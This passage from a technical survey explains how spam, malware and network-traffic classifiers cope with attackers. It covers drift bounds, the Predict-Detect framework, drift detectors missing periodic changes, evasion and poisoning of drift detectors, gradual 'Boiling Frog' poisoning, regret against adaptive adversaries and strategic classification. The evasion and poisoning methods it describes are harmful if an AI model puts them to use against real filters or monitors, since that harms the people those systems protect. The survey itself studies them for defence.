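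Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) give this derivation in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. They credit the bound to Long's (1999) *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* and note that it is tight, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. An earlier paper, *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, states almost the same relation as a limit on the drift for a given error ε. To stay within ε of the best classifier, the drift per step must be at most of the order of ε³/d, and a drift of at most the order of ε³/(d log(1/ε)) is sufficient.

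The exponent is different if the correct labels follow a fixed rule that some classifier in the family matches exactly. The sampling error is then about d/n, and balancing it against nΔ gives √(dΔ), or 0.01 in the slower of the two examples. *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) had already given a bound of d^(2/3)Δ^(1/2) for this case, which has the same square root in Δ but a higher power of d.

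All these formulas describe how the error scales, but they do not predict the error of a given filter. The constants can be large (Mazzetto and Upfal's proof multiplies the sampling error by 21), and so can d. For the linear filters that Lowd and Meek attacked, with about 290,000 features, the cube-root formula provides no guarantee because it gives an error above 1 even at the slower rate of drift.

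### When the change is a jump

Suppose that half of all mail is spam and every spammer adopts a new disguise on the same night. The distribution then moves by a total variation distance of 0.5 from one message to the next, which is more than any useful bound on Δ allows.

A defender can still recover if he adjusts the window to the data. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm does this without knowing the rate of drift. It compares the latest r messages with the latest 2r, using the classifier in the family whose average result differs most between the two sets. If that difference is small enough to be due to chance, the algorithm doubles r and compares again. Otherwise, it stops and trains on the latest r messages. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. After a single jump, the best window starts at the jump, so the error k messages later is about √(d/k).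 With d = 10, this is 0.32 after 100 labelled messages and 0.1 after 1,000.

An attacker who changes his method once every 100,000 messages does limited harm, while one who changes it every 100 messages keeps the filter permanently out of date. When changes are abrupt, treating an attack as concept drift works if defenders can collect labels faster than attackers can find new ways to evade the filter.

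Choosing the window by the speed of change is also a problem because the theorem assumes that the drift does not depend on the window. In the threshold example, the spam changed sharply in every round because the filter kept forgetting earlier spam. A defender who measured that drift would choose a short window, which would keep the cycle going.

Drift researchers have a partial answer to forgetting. Korycki and Krawczyk mention systems that store a model for each earlier state of the stream and reuse it when that state recurs. But such a system recalls the right model only after an old attack has reappeared, so some spam gets through each time.

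### Drift that depends on the classifier

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, classify attacks as drift but argue that most drift methods handle them badly. They distinguish adversarial drift from other drift by three marks:

- It changes only the malicious class.
- It is a function of the deployed classifier, because the attacker studies the classifier before he tries to evade it.
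- It always aims to make that classifier fail.

Dalvi and colleagues distinguished adversarial learning from concept drift because attackers change the data in response to the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic agree that attackers do this, but they use it to define a type of concept drift, and they think the methods of drift research are a good place to start.

The marks that distinguish an attack from other concept drift are hard to check in practice. A defender with labelled data can see whether only the malicious class has changed, but drift unrelated to the filter can have the same effect. Spammers who switch from selling watches to selling diet pills change only the spam, even if they have never thought about the filter. To establish that the change depends on the filter, the defender would have to know what mail would have arrived with a different one, and the attacker's aims do not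 appear in the data either.

The marks are more useful for designing a classifier than for diagnosing a change. If attackers respond to the classifier they can probe, the defender's choice of classifier partly determines the drift. Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate this with two features that both equal 1 for legitimate items and 0 for malicious ones. Suppose the classifier requires both features to be 1. An attacker who probes it learns to send items with both set to 1. Because these are identical to legitimate items, the defender can neither detect the attack from the inputs nor fix the classifier by retraining. A classifier that uses only the first feature is easier to evade, but probing it doesn't reveal that the second one matters. An attacker who leaves the second feature at 0 will get through, but the defender can still use that feature to tell the attacker's items from legitimate ones.

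Sethi and Kantardzic credit Kantchelian and colleagues (2013) with the idea of data nullification, in which an attacker learns so much about the training data that he can imitate legitimate items perfectly. The defender then has to find new features, which is tedious manual work. On this account, it can be worth making evasion slightly easier if that keeps attacks detectable.

### The Predict-Detect framework

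Sethi and Kantardzic's system, Predict-Detect, trains two classifiers on separate sets of features. It ranks all features by how well they separate the classes and assigns them alternately to the two classifiers, so that both are accurate. One classifier, the prediction model, labels the incoming items, and anyone can probe it. The other, the detection model, also labels every item, but its output stays hidden. An attacker who has learned to fool the prediction model will usually only partly fool the detection model, so the two begin to disagree more often.

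The system keeps a running average of this disagreement, giving older items less weight. It flags a possible attack when the average moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, which the developers estimate by cross-validation on the training data. It requests labels from a person only after raising this flag. If the labels confirm that accuracy has dropped, it retrains both models, with either the same division of features or a new one.

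In the experiments, a simulated attacker probed the prediction model, generated new items from those the model had accepted, and discarded any that seemed likely to arouse suspicion. There were five such attacks in a stream of 100,000 items, half of them malicious. The table gives the percentage accuracy over the whole stream. The Predict-Detect column is for the version that divides the features again after each attack, and the last column is for a system that receives every correct label immediately.

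| Data | Never retrained | MD3 | Predict-Detect | All labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 55.1 | 54.9 | 90.5 | 94.8 |
| Mouse movements of humans and bots | 54.8 | 54.9 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| Phishing websites | 50.7 | 62.4 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| Handwritten digits 0 and 8 | 52.9 | 73.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 |

A classifier that accepts everything would score 50% on these streams, so the attacks left the unchanged classifier almost useless. MD3 did little better on two of the four datasets because the attacker avoided inputs the classifier was unsure about. Sethi and Kantardzic, who developed MD3, had found it reliable for ordinary drift. This is good evidence that a detector can work well on ordinary drift and still fail against someone trying to avoid it.

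Predict-Detect needed labels for 5% of the stream when it divided the features again, and for 5% to 7% when it kept the old division. The paper's abstract gives an average below 6%. This share depends on how often attacks occur as well as on the method. Each alarm requires 1,000 labels, so five attacks in 100,000 items require labels for 5% of the stream, and an attacker who struck ten times as often would push the share towards 50%.

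Malicious items are also much rarer in most real streams. In a test on synthetic data with 10% malicious items, only a tenth of the items collected after an alarm were labeled. Performance was measured by the F-measure, which combines the share of malicious items that the classifier catches with the share of flagged items that are actually malicious. The F-measure was 0.72 when the system chose which items to label at random, and 0.86 when it took up to half of them from items on which the two models disagreed.

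The largest uncertainty is whether the hidden model would stay effective. The simulated attacker learned only from the prediction model's outputs. A real attacker might train their own classifier on public examples and discover which features matter, or copy whole passages from genuine newsletters, which would reproduce the hidden features as well as the visible ones. Splitting the features again also exposes some that had been hidden. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that an attacker could combine what they learn over several rounds, though they had found no documented case of this.

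### Changes that detectors miss

Many drift detectors compare two windows of data, such as the latest 1,000 messages and the 1,000 before them. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) shows that, with enough data to eliminate sampling error, a detector that slides two windows of length l along the stream misses a change if and only if the change repeats with period l. For example, if spam alternates between runs of 500 plain and 500 padded messages, any 1,000 consecutive messages contain the same mixture, so the detector misses the change in distribution every 500 messages.

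A detector with a fixed reference window misses variation that has a period equal to the sliding window's length and the same average as the reference data. If the reference window instead grows to include all data up to the present, the detector misses only changes that happened before monitoring began.

Hinder and colleagues tested these results on streams of 1,000 examples with sliding windows of 100. They recorded the smallest p-value the detector found in each stream, which should be close to zero if the detector detects the drift. On a periodic stream, this value was typically between 0.27 and 0.39 with two sliding windows, and 0.00 with a growing reference window. The other combinations also matched the theory, with one exception.

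A defender can combine detectors with different blind spots, or use a block-based detector, which this attack can't evade because it looks for any change within a single window. Hinder and colleagues also caution that their constructions might be numerically unstable. Under the theorem, an attacker can hide from a spam filter's drift detector how he times familiar messages, but he can't hide a wholly new kind of message if the detector has enough data. The new kind has a frequency of zero in the old data and a positive frequency afterwards, so its arrival must change some window's average.

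### Evading the classifier and the detector together

An attack on a system with a drift detector has to get past both the classifier and the detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies this problem for malware. The defender manually inspects the 500 programs that look least like the training data, out of about 6,200 in one of the two datasets. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels the program as harmless and the program is not among those 500. The attacker knows 10% of the training data, builds substitute models, and looks for one modification to apply to any malicious program without breaking it.

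Larger modifications usually make it easier to fool a classifier, but they could make the whole attack less successful when the detector was CADE. CADE measures how far a program lies from the centre of each known class, and heavily modified programs looked unlike anything in the training data. The other detector, Transcendent, judged programs in these experiments by their distance from a decision boundary. A heavily modified program can lie far from the boundary on the harmless side, and Transcendent then treats it as a typical harmless program. Large modifications were therefore more successful against Transcendent, provided the attacker had designed them using a substitute for the classifier.

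Yang and colleagues found a similar effect for poisoning. Their attacker added his modification to harmless programs so that models retrained on them would associate it with harmless software. The defender correctly labelled these programs as harmless and used them for training. Adding more poisoned programs could make the attack less successful, because CADE's model has to reconstruct its training examples, and as the number of poisoned ones grew, it moved examples with the modification away from the centre of the harmless class.

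So a drift detector can stop attacks that would have fooled the classifier alone, even if nobody designed the detector with attackers in mind. How much it helps depends on details of the detector that an attacker can also study. The poisoning attack is also an exception to one of Sethi and Kantardzic's marks, because it changes the harmless class.

### Poisoning that looks like slow drift

A defender cannot safely adapt to all slow changes and investigate only fast ones, because attacks can be gradual and ordinary drift can be sudden. Huang and colleagues describe a gradual attack on a network monitor. The monitor learned which patterns account for most of the variation in normal traffic and raised an alarm when traffic departed from them. Every week it retrained on the previous week's traffic, excluding everything it had flagged as abnormal.

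The attacker wanted to flood one route through the network without setting off the alarm. He first sent a small amount of useless traffic along that route, then a little more each week. The monitor checked each week's traffic using a model whose training data included his earlier traffic, so it accepted most of the increase and trained on that too. Large variations on the route gradually came to look normal. Huang and colleagues call this Boiling Frog poisoning, after the folk tale that a frog won't notice if the water heats up slowly enough.

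They tried weekly increases of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. At 5% and 15%, the monitor missed a much larger share of later flooding attacks within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. Real traffic can easily grow by 1% a week for innocent reasons.

A sliding window should work best when drift is slow, and the monitor did keep up with the traffic. This was a problem because part of the traffic came from the attacker. The theory of bounded drift guarantees a good fit to the current distribution, which was harmless during the poisoning. The harm came in the week of the flood. Innocent changes can also be abrupt, as when a sensor breaks, so the speed of a change is not a reliable sign of whether it is an attack.

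An attacker can also exploit the alarm. Korycki and Krawczyk describe poisoning that imitates drift, so that the system discards a good classifier and trains a new one on false data. False examples injected during a real change can slow or prevent the adaptation the system needs. They can also use up the labelling budget, even if the labeller recognises every one as false.

### Making drift methods aware of the attacker

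Supporters of the second view can reply that these are faults of particular methods, and that a drift method can take the attacker into account. Predict-Detect does so by hiding part of what it has learned. Korycki and Krawczyk propose a detector that learns to reconstruct recent data, monitors the trend in its reconstruction error, and limits the influence of corrupted examples during training. They distinguish real drift from attacks by assuming that drift becomes more present as the stream continues, while attacks tend to be periodic and make up a small part of the data. Boiling Frog poisoning does not fit this assumption because the attack grows steadily.

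Huang and colleagues describe two defences that don't require the defender to identify the cause of a change. Antidote, which replaces the network monitor's learning method, finds patterns using a median-based measure of spread that a minority of extreme values can't shift very far. Reject On Negative Impact, a defence for the SpamBayes filter, trains one filter with a new message and one without it, and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse on a set of labelled messages. This defence rejected every message from the dictionary attacks. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly from 98% to 95%, but raised the share of spam classified correctly from 80% to 87%. Since it tests one message at a time, it would probably miss an attack in which each message does very little harm.

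It is harder to decide how long the defender should keep old data. For one type of anomaly detector, Huang and colleagues report that if the defender never discards old data, the number of examples an attacker must control grows exponentially with the distance he wants to move the model. But keeping all the data also makes the detector slow to follow innocent changes. A short window lets it follow them faster but makes the model easier for an attacker to move. The best length of memory therefore depends on whether the change comes from an attacker, so the defender can't be as indifferent to causes as the second view suggests. A spam filter could treat the two classes differently, learning about legitimate mail from a recent window while keeping examples of every past attack. This would stop the cycle in the threshold example, but the defender would have to screen what he keeps for planted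 messages.

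## Third view: online learning already covers an adversary

A defender who treats an attack as drift still has to guess whether an attacker is behind it, because how long he should keep old data depends on the answer. Supporters of the third view think online learning makes this guess unnecessary. Its guarantees hold for every possible sequence of messages, including one sent by a spammer who knows the learning algorithm and has watched everything it has done so far. If these supporters are right, attacks need no separate theory, because online learning never assumed that the data were i.i.d.

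### Weighting filters by their mistakes

Suppose the defender has N filters and can use a different one for each message. Write ℓ_t(i) = 1 if filter i errs on message t and 0 if it does not, and I_t for the filter he uses on that message. His regret after T messages is

Regret(T) = Σ ℓ_t(I_t) − minᵢ Σ ℓ_t(i),

the number of mistakes he made minus the number that the best single filter would have made on the same mail. The multiplicative-weights algorithm keeps the expected value of this difference small:

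1. Give every filter a weight of 1.
2. For each message, draw a filter at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and use its label.
3. When the correct label arrives, multiply the weight of every filter that erred by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. Leave the other weights alone and go back to step 2.

For 100 filters and 10,000 messages, the best η is about 0.061, so each mistake reduces a filter's weight by 6%. A filter that has made 100 more mistakes than another has 0.2% of the other's weight, so the defender hardly ever draws it.

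The proof follows the total weight. Let p_t be the probability that the filter drawn for message t errs, which is the share of the total weight that the erring filters hold. Step 3 multiplies the total by 1 − p_t(1 − e^(−η)), and a lemma of Hoeffding's shows that this factor is at most exp(−ηp_t + η²/8). The total starts at N. It can never fall below the weight of the best filter, which is e^(−ηL) if that filter makes L mistakes. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

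Σ p_t ≤ L + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The left-hand side is the defender's expected number of mistakes. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes the sum of the last two terms, which is then √((T/2) ln N). With 100 filters and 10,000 messages, the defender makes on average at most 152 more mistakes than the best filter, or about 1.5 per 100 messages. With a million filters, this bound rises only to 263.

Under the i.i.d. assumption, 10,000 test messages were enough to measure 100 filters at once to within 2.0 percentage points. Without any assumption about the mail, a defender can stay within 1.5 points of the best filter. The strongest argument for the third view is that the defender seems to lose almost nothing by dropping the assumption.

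### An adversary who watches the learner

An oblivious adversary, such as the weather, does not react to what the learner has done, while an adaptive one, such as a spammer with a test account, may.

The random draw in step 2 protects the defender against both. Suppose he has two filters, one that blocks everything and one that passes everything, and chooses between them by a fixed rule. An adversary who knows the rule can work out the next choice and send a message that this filter gets wrong. The defender then errs on all 10,000 messages. Exactly one of the two filters is right each time, so the better one errs on at most 5,000, and the defender's regret is at least 5,000. The adversary can compute all the choices in advance, so he doesn't need to watch. The distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries therefore matters in the worst case only when the learner randomises, as Haghtalab,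 Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) point out in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*.

If the defender draws the filter at random, the adversary may know every weight and every past draw, but he has to choose his message before the next draw. The probability of a mistake on that message is then p_t, however he chose it. The inequality for the total weight holds for each message separately and for any pattern of errors among the filters, including one that depends on earlier draws. The bound of 152 concerns expected mistakes, and the actual number of mistakes can be higher by chance. By a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent rounds, there is a 95% chance that the actual number exceeds the expected number by no more than 122.

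In practice, the defender has to randomly choose a filter for every message. If he chose one only each morning, a spammer could identify it with a few test messages and exploit it for the rest of the day.

### Reactive security

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) uses the same algorithm to divide a company's security budget. Security experts often dismiss reacting to past attacks as short-sighted and advise companies to look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Barth and colleagues examine how much a company loses if it reacts to attacks systematically.

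They represent the company's systems as a graph. Each vertex is a state, such as the attacker controlling the web server, and each edge is a step he can take, such as moving from the web server to the customer database. The defender spreads a budget B over the edges, and every unit he puts on an edge makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. In each round the attacker sees the allocation and picks a path. He earns the rewards at the vertices he reaches and pays the cost of the edges. The defender then finds out which edges the attacker used and shifts budget towards them by a multiplicative rule. He never learns the rewards, and he learns that an edge exists only when the attacker uses it.

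The attacker's average profit exceeds what he would have made against the best fixed allocation by at most B√(ln|E| / 2T), plus a term that shrinks like 1/T, where B is the defender's budget, |E| is the number of edges and T is the number of attacks. For 100 edges that are equally hard to defend, each with an attack surface of 1 in the model's units, and 10,000 attacks, this bound is about 1.6% of the budget. The reactive defender can also do much better than a forward-looking one who has misjudged the attacker. Suppose there are 20 targets and all the reward is at one of them. A defender who doesn't know where the reward is spreads his budget evenly, and the attacker then earns 20 times the return on his spending that he would against an informed defender. The reactive defender finds the right target by seeing where the attacks go.

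Barth and colleagues score the fixed allocation on the attacks that occurred, which the attacker chose in response to the reactive defence. In their model this favours the fixed allocation, because an attacker who wants only profit would have chosen his paths to exploit that allocation and earned at least as much. So the reactive defender does at least as well as the theorem promises when compared with a fixed defence facing such an attacker.

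Barth and colleagues name three conditions: the defender can observe the attacks, can move the budget without penalty, and faces no single catastrophic attack, since reacting is no use if there is no next round. They also assume that each extra unit of budget raises the attacker's cost by the same amount, which suits a manager dividing staff among projects better than an engineer patching one bug. They advise taking all past attacks into account, with less weight on older ones, and not overreacting to the latest. The threshold filter that cycled forever did overreact to the latest attack, and a learner that remembered every past attack would have solved the same problem.

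### Low regret with many mistakes

A regret bound limits how much worse the algorithm does than the best fixed choice. If the best of 100 filters misses 40% of a new kind of spam, the algorithm may miss 41.5% of it and still meet its guarantee. All 100 may share a weakness, for instance because the defender trained them on the same old mail, and reweighting the filters cannot remove it. So the bound limits the total number of mistakes only when combined with an assumption about how well the best filter will do.

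The defender could try to ensure a good filter by comparing his results with those of a very large family of filters. The bound grows only with ln N, but it becomes infinite for an infinite family, and for some simple infinite families no algorithm can do better.

One family of filters blocks a message when its score, a number between 0 and 1, is at or above a threshold. This family is easy to learn from i.i.d. data. If some threshold classifies 1,000 independent messages perfectly, we can hide one at random and choose any threshold that is right on the other 999. That threshold can be wrong on the hidden message only if it is the highest-scoring legitimate message or the lowest-scoring spam, so the probability of a mistake is at most 2 in 1,000.

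An adversary can make the same family unlearnable. He first sends a message with a score of 0.5 and tosses a coin for its correct label. If the label is spam, the perfect threshold must lie at or below 0.5, so his next message scores 0.25. If the label is legitimate, his next message scores 0.75. He keeps sending the midpoint of the remaining interval and tossing a coin for the label. Any learner therefore misclassifies half the messages on average, or 5,000 out of 10,000. Some threshold in the last interval classifies every message correctly, so the expected regret over T messages is T/2.

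This adversary ignores the learner. He could toss all his coins in advance and write down the whole sequence. The learner fails because each score depends on the earlier labels, so the past never contains anything useful about the next message.

Learning theory uses different measures of difficulty for i.i.d. data and worst-case sequences. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, which is why i.i.d. data suffice to learn them. The measure for worst-case sequences is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on every deterministic learner while some member of the family makes none. For thresholds it is infinite, as *Online Learning* (2011) notes. The optimal regret grows like √T times the square root of this dimension. In a real filter, however, scores have limited precision, and with 1,024 possible scores the adversary runs out of midpoints after about ten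 messages. The example is therefore a weak objection to learning a single threshold online, but a good reason not to assume that a family of classifiers with low test error will also have low regret.

### Adversaries with limited precision

The midpoint attack requires the adversary to set each message's score very precisely. After 20 messages, the interval he has to hit is only about one millionth wide. Smoothed analysis prevents such precision by having him choose a probability distribution in each round, from which the message is drawn at random. The distribution can depend on all earlier rounds, but it must be σ-smooth, meaning that its density is nowhere more than 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution. At σ = 1 the messages are uniform and i.i.d., and as σ approaches 0 the adversary regains full control.

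With σ = 0.01, the adversary can give any interval at most 100 times its probability under the uniform distribution. He can still aim at the midpoint for the first few rounds. After the interval has halved ten times, his chance of landing a point in it is below 10%, and after 17 times it is below 0.1%.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for a family with VC dimension d, there is an algorithm whose regret against any adaptive σ-smooth adversary is at most of the order of

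√(Td ln(1/σ)) + d ln(T/σ),

up to logarithmic factors. For thresholds with σ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 230 before constants, where the unrestricted adversary could force 5,000. The VC dimension, which governs learning from i.i.d. data, governs this problem too.

The main obstacle to the proof was that the adversary can adapt. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) explains that if he fixes his distributions in advance, the messages are independent though not identically distributed, and most of the i.i.d. theory still applies. Once he adapts, the usual argument for uniform convergence fails. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by simulating him. In each round, they draw k points uniformly at random and let the adversary take one, accepting points with probabilities that reproduce the distribution he wanted. If k is somewhat larger than 1/σ,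 he almost always finds an acceptable point. With σ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, 2,000 points per round are more than enough. All his messages then come from a pool of 20 million i.i.d. points, and the standard theory limits how much damage he can do by picking from the pool.

A spammer is probably not a smooth adversary. Typing errors and measurement noise smooth data from people who aren't trying to be exact, but a spammer chooses every character of his message and can send a million identical copies, which puts all the probability on one point. Any smoothness would have to come from parts of the input that he doesn't control, such as headers that mail relays add.

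The definition also needs a base measure to replace "uniform", and no one knows the right one for email. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) notes that most earlier algorithms needed some knowledge of the base measure, which limits where they apply. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2026) studies the harder case in which a base measure exists but the learner doesn't know it. In *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, Liu and Roy (2026) prove that not knowing the base measure makes some problems strictly harder for learners that predict probabilities. Their upper bound is also weaker against adaptive adversaries than against oblivious ones.

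### Attacks that the learner provoked

A more basic objection concerns the definition of regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret loses much of its meaning when the adversary adapts. To make the dependence visible, they write the loss in round t as f_t(X₁, …, X_t), a function of all the learner's choices up to that point. Regret is then

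Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − min_y Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y).

The second sum scores the rival choice y against an adversary who is still responding to X₁, …, X_{t−1}. No defender could ever be in that position: the spammers would have to react to the filters he really used while he secretly used another. Arora and colleagues propose to compare him instead with what would have happened if he had used y from the start. They call the difference policy regret:

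Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y).

The two definitions agree for an oblivious adversary. Against an adaptive adversary, a learner can achieve low regret by making the alternatives look bad. If some choice always provokes the adversary into making every option lose in the next round, a learner who repeats that choice forever has almost no regret.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. For example, a defender might choose its first filter, A or B, with equal probability. The first round has no loss. In every later round, the adversary imposes a loss of 1 if the first filter was A and 0 if it was B, regardless of what the defender does after the first round.

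Over 1,000 rounds, his expected loss is half of 999, or 499.5. His regret is 0, because both filters would have had the same loss in each round. If he had used B throughout, he would have lost nothing, so his policy regret is 499.5. More filters don't help him. If he starts with one of 100 at random, the adversary can punish any 50 of them and get the same result. If he always starts with the same one, the adversary punishes that one, and the policy regret rises to 999.

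A defender's first move can have permanent effects even if the adversary doesn't bear a grudge forever. If a filter uses all the informative features, attackers can learn from it how to imitate legitimate mail perfectly. Every later filter would then do badly, but ordinary regret would be low, because it compares the defender only with other filters facing the same well-informed attackers. Sethi and Kantardzic tried to keep attackers from learning this much by hiding half of the informative features.

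### Adversaries with short memories

The proof depends on the adversary remembering the first round. If the adversary's behaviour instead depends only on the defender's current choice and the m choices before it, the defender can find out how the adversary responds to a filter by using it for long enough.

Arora and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They divide the T rounds into batches of length τ, which is longer than m. At the start of each batch, an ordinary online algorithm picks a filter, and the defender uses it for the whole batch. At the end, the algorithm receives the average loss as if the batch had been a single round. During the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary may still be reacting to the previous filter. After that he behaves exactly as he would if the defender had never used anything else. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the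 batched version has policy regret of at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term, which counts the contaminated rounds, but they give the algorithm fewer chances to learn, so the first term grows. When R(J) is of order √J, the first term is of order √(Tτ). The best τ is then proportional to T^(1/3), and the policy regret is of order T^(2/3) instead of √T.

The algorithm inside the batches has to work with bandit feedback, so it sees only the loss of the filter in use. The defender sees how spammers responded to filter A but not how they would have responded to filter B. EXP3, a relative of multiplicative weights, is designed for this setting, and its regret with k choices is at most √(7Tk ln k). With 10 filters and a million rounds, this bound is about 12,700 mistakes, or 1.3 per 100 messages. With batches of 18 messages and an adversary who remembers one round,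 the bound on policy regret is about 109,000, or 11 per 100, and it grows in proportion to m + 1.

Arora and colleagues did not know whether the slower rate was necessary. Later work settled the question for bandit feedback. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that a 2014 lower bound by Dekel and others matches the order T^(2/3), and that it holds even if the adversary only penalizes the learner for switching actions.

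The 2018 paper also proves that low regret and low policy regret can be incompatible. In its example, the learner earns ½ for repeating the action he took in the last two rounds, 1 for switching to a different one, and 0 whenever his last two actions differed. Never switching earns ½ a round, which is the best he can do over time. But his regret over T rounds is T/2, because switching in any given round would have earned 1. He can have low regret only by earning almost nothing. The two goals are compatible if the opponent pursues his own interest with a low-regret algorithm that is stable, meaning that his last few observations have little influence on what he does next. Multiplicative weights is stable in this sense. A spammer who adjusts his messages gradually would be such an opponent, but one who suddenly abandons a disguise would not.

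Later papers restrict the adversary in other ways. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the adversary remember everything but limits the total size of its reactions to the order of √T. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) assumes that players behave similarly after similar histories, and compares the learner with strategies that themselves respond to the history of play. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the opponent's policy depends on the learner's last m policies through a fixed rule. A defender would have to judge which of these restrictions the attackers meet, although the third view was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

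### Strategic classification in rounds

The most useful restriction may be that each sender responds only to the current filter. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) study this case in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, with a spam filter as their running example. In each round, the defender commits to a linear filter. A sender then sees the filter and may alter his message by a distance of at most δ to get it through. The defender sees the altered message and its correct label. Chen and colleagues measure the defender's Stackelberg regret, which compares his performance with that of the best fixed filter if every sender had responded to that filter.

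They construct a case with two filters, here called A and B, in which choosing by ordinary regret selects the wrong one. The table gives the share of messages each filter gets wrong, depending on which filter the senders were responding to.

| | Senders respond to A | Senders respond to B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of A | 20% | 90% |
| Errors of B | 5% | 25% |

In use, filter A makes mistakes on 20% of messages and filter B on 25%, so A is better. But suppose the defender uses A for 10,000 messages and makes 2,000 mistakes. B would have made only 500 on the same mail, because the spammers had not disguised their messages to get past B, so his regret is 1,500. If he uses B throughout, he makes 2,500 mistakes but has no regret, because A would have made 9,000 on that mail. Three quarters of all messages are legitimate but need a small edit to pass A. Their senders don't make that edit when B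 is in use, so A would have blocked them all. A standard online algorithm would therefore settle on B, the worse filter. Chen and colleagues prove that in this case any sequence of choices whose regret grows more slowly than T has Stackelberg regret proportional to T, and any sequence whose Stackelberg regret grows more slowly than T has regret proportional to T.

Most of these senders are legitimate, and the defender is glad when their edits succeed. Their interests are therefore not exactly opposed to the defender's, unlike those of the attackers in Barth and colleagues' work. As a result, testing one filter on mail written for another can make the tested filter look much better or much worse than it is.

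Chen and colleagues' algorithm, GRINDER, uses the limit δ to work out how other filters would have labelled the sender's message. If the defender sees an altered message r, the original lies within δ of r, and the sender's response to any other filter lies within 2δ of r. A filter whose boundary is further than 2δ from r would therefore give all possible responses the same label, so the defender knows its loss without having used it. The defender lacks this information only for filters whose boundary passes within 2δ of r.

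Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, replace distance with a graph that connects each set of features to those an applicant could change them into. They show that the halving algorithm, a standard method, can fail badly. The algorithm follows the majority of the classifiers that have made no mistake so far. When one of N classifiers is perfect and nobody manipulates, it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining classifiers.

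Now suppose a qualified loan applicant has features x₀, which she can change to any of x₁ to x₁₀. There are ten classifiers, and classifier i accepts only xᵢ. If the bank used classifier i alone, she would change her features to xᵢ and get the loan. But each xᵢ gets only one vote in ten, so the majority accepts nothing. She keeps x₀, and the bank wrongly rejects her. No single classifier would have made this mistake, so the algorithm eliminates none and repeats the error with every such applicant.

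Ahmadi and colleagues repair the algorithm by accepting an applicant's features when at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining classifiers accept them, where Δ is the largest number of changes open to any applicant. Every mistake eliminates at least that fraction of the remaining classifiers, so an algorithm that starts with N classifiers makes at most (Δ + 2) ln N mistakes. For Δ = 10 and 100 classifiers, the limit is 55 mistakes, compared with 6 for halving when applicants can't manipulate their features. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes.

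To benefit from randomising, the bank should draw one of the ten classifiers at random, hide the draw from whoever chooses the next applicant, and reveal it to the applicant herself. A qualified applicant who knows the draw moves to the right features and gets her loan every time, whereas one who knows only the probabilities has to guess and succeeds one time in ten. An unqualified applicant who starts at x₃ and can't reach the other nine gets through one time in ten in either case. Ahmadi and colleagues obtain Stackelberg regret of order T^(2/3) against oblivious adversaries and T^(3/4) against adaptive ones when the draw is revealed to the applicant, but the regret can be proportional to T when it is hidden from her.

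Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, lower the adaptive rate to √(T ln N), the same as for ordinary online learning. For 100 classifiers and 10,000 rounds, this reduces about 1,900 mistakes to about 215, before constants. The learner usually sees only altered features. To see genuine ones, Ahmadi and colleagues had the learner accept everyone in randomly chosen rounds, when nobody has a reason to alter anything. Hutton and colleagues noticed that every rejection is just as informative, because people alter their features only if it gets them accepted, so anyone the classifier rejects must have genuine features. Their algorithm still accepts everyone in about 2% of the 10,000 rounds, which for a spam filter would mean letting some 200 messages through unchecked.

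*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) shows how much depends on seeing the original features. If some classifier is perfect and the learner sees those features before choosing its own classifier, manipulation multiplies the number of mistakes by only about ln Δ.

These results come closest to supporting the third view, because they account for the responses that a rival filter would have met and still allow an adversary to choose who comes next. They rely on a model of the attacker from the first view, so the learner must know which alterations are possible. Hutton and colleagues cite a proof that without this knowledge the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to N rather than ln N. Stackelberg regret also keeps the sequence of senders fixed. It accounts for how each spammer would have disguised his message against another filter, but not for the possibility that he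 might have given up after a week of failures and never sent it.

### Labels that come late or never

Every algorithm described so far learns something from each round. Multiplicative weights needs the correct label of every message, and the algorithms for strategic classification need it before the next round. Spam filters get most labels late, from users who report a message hours after it arrives, and many labels never arrive.

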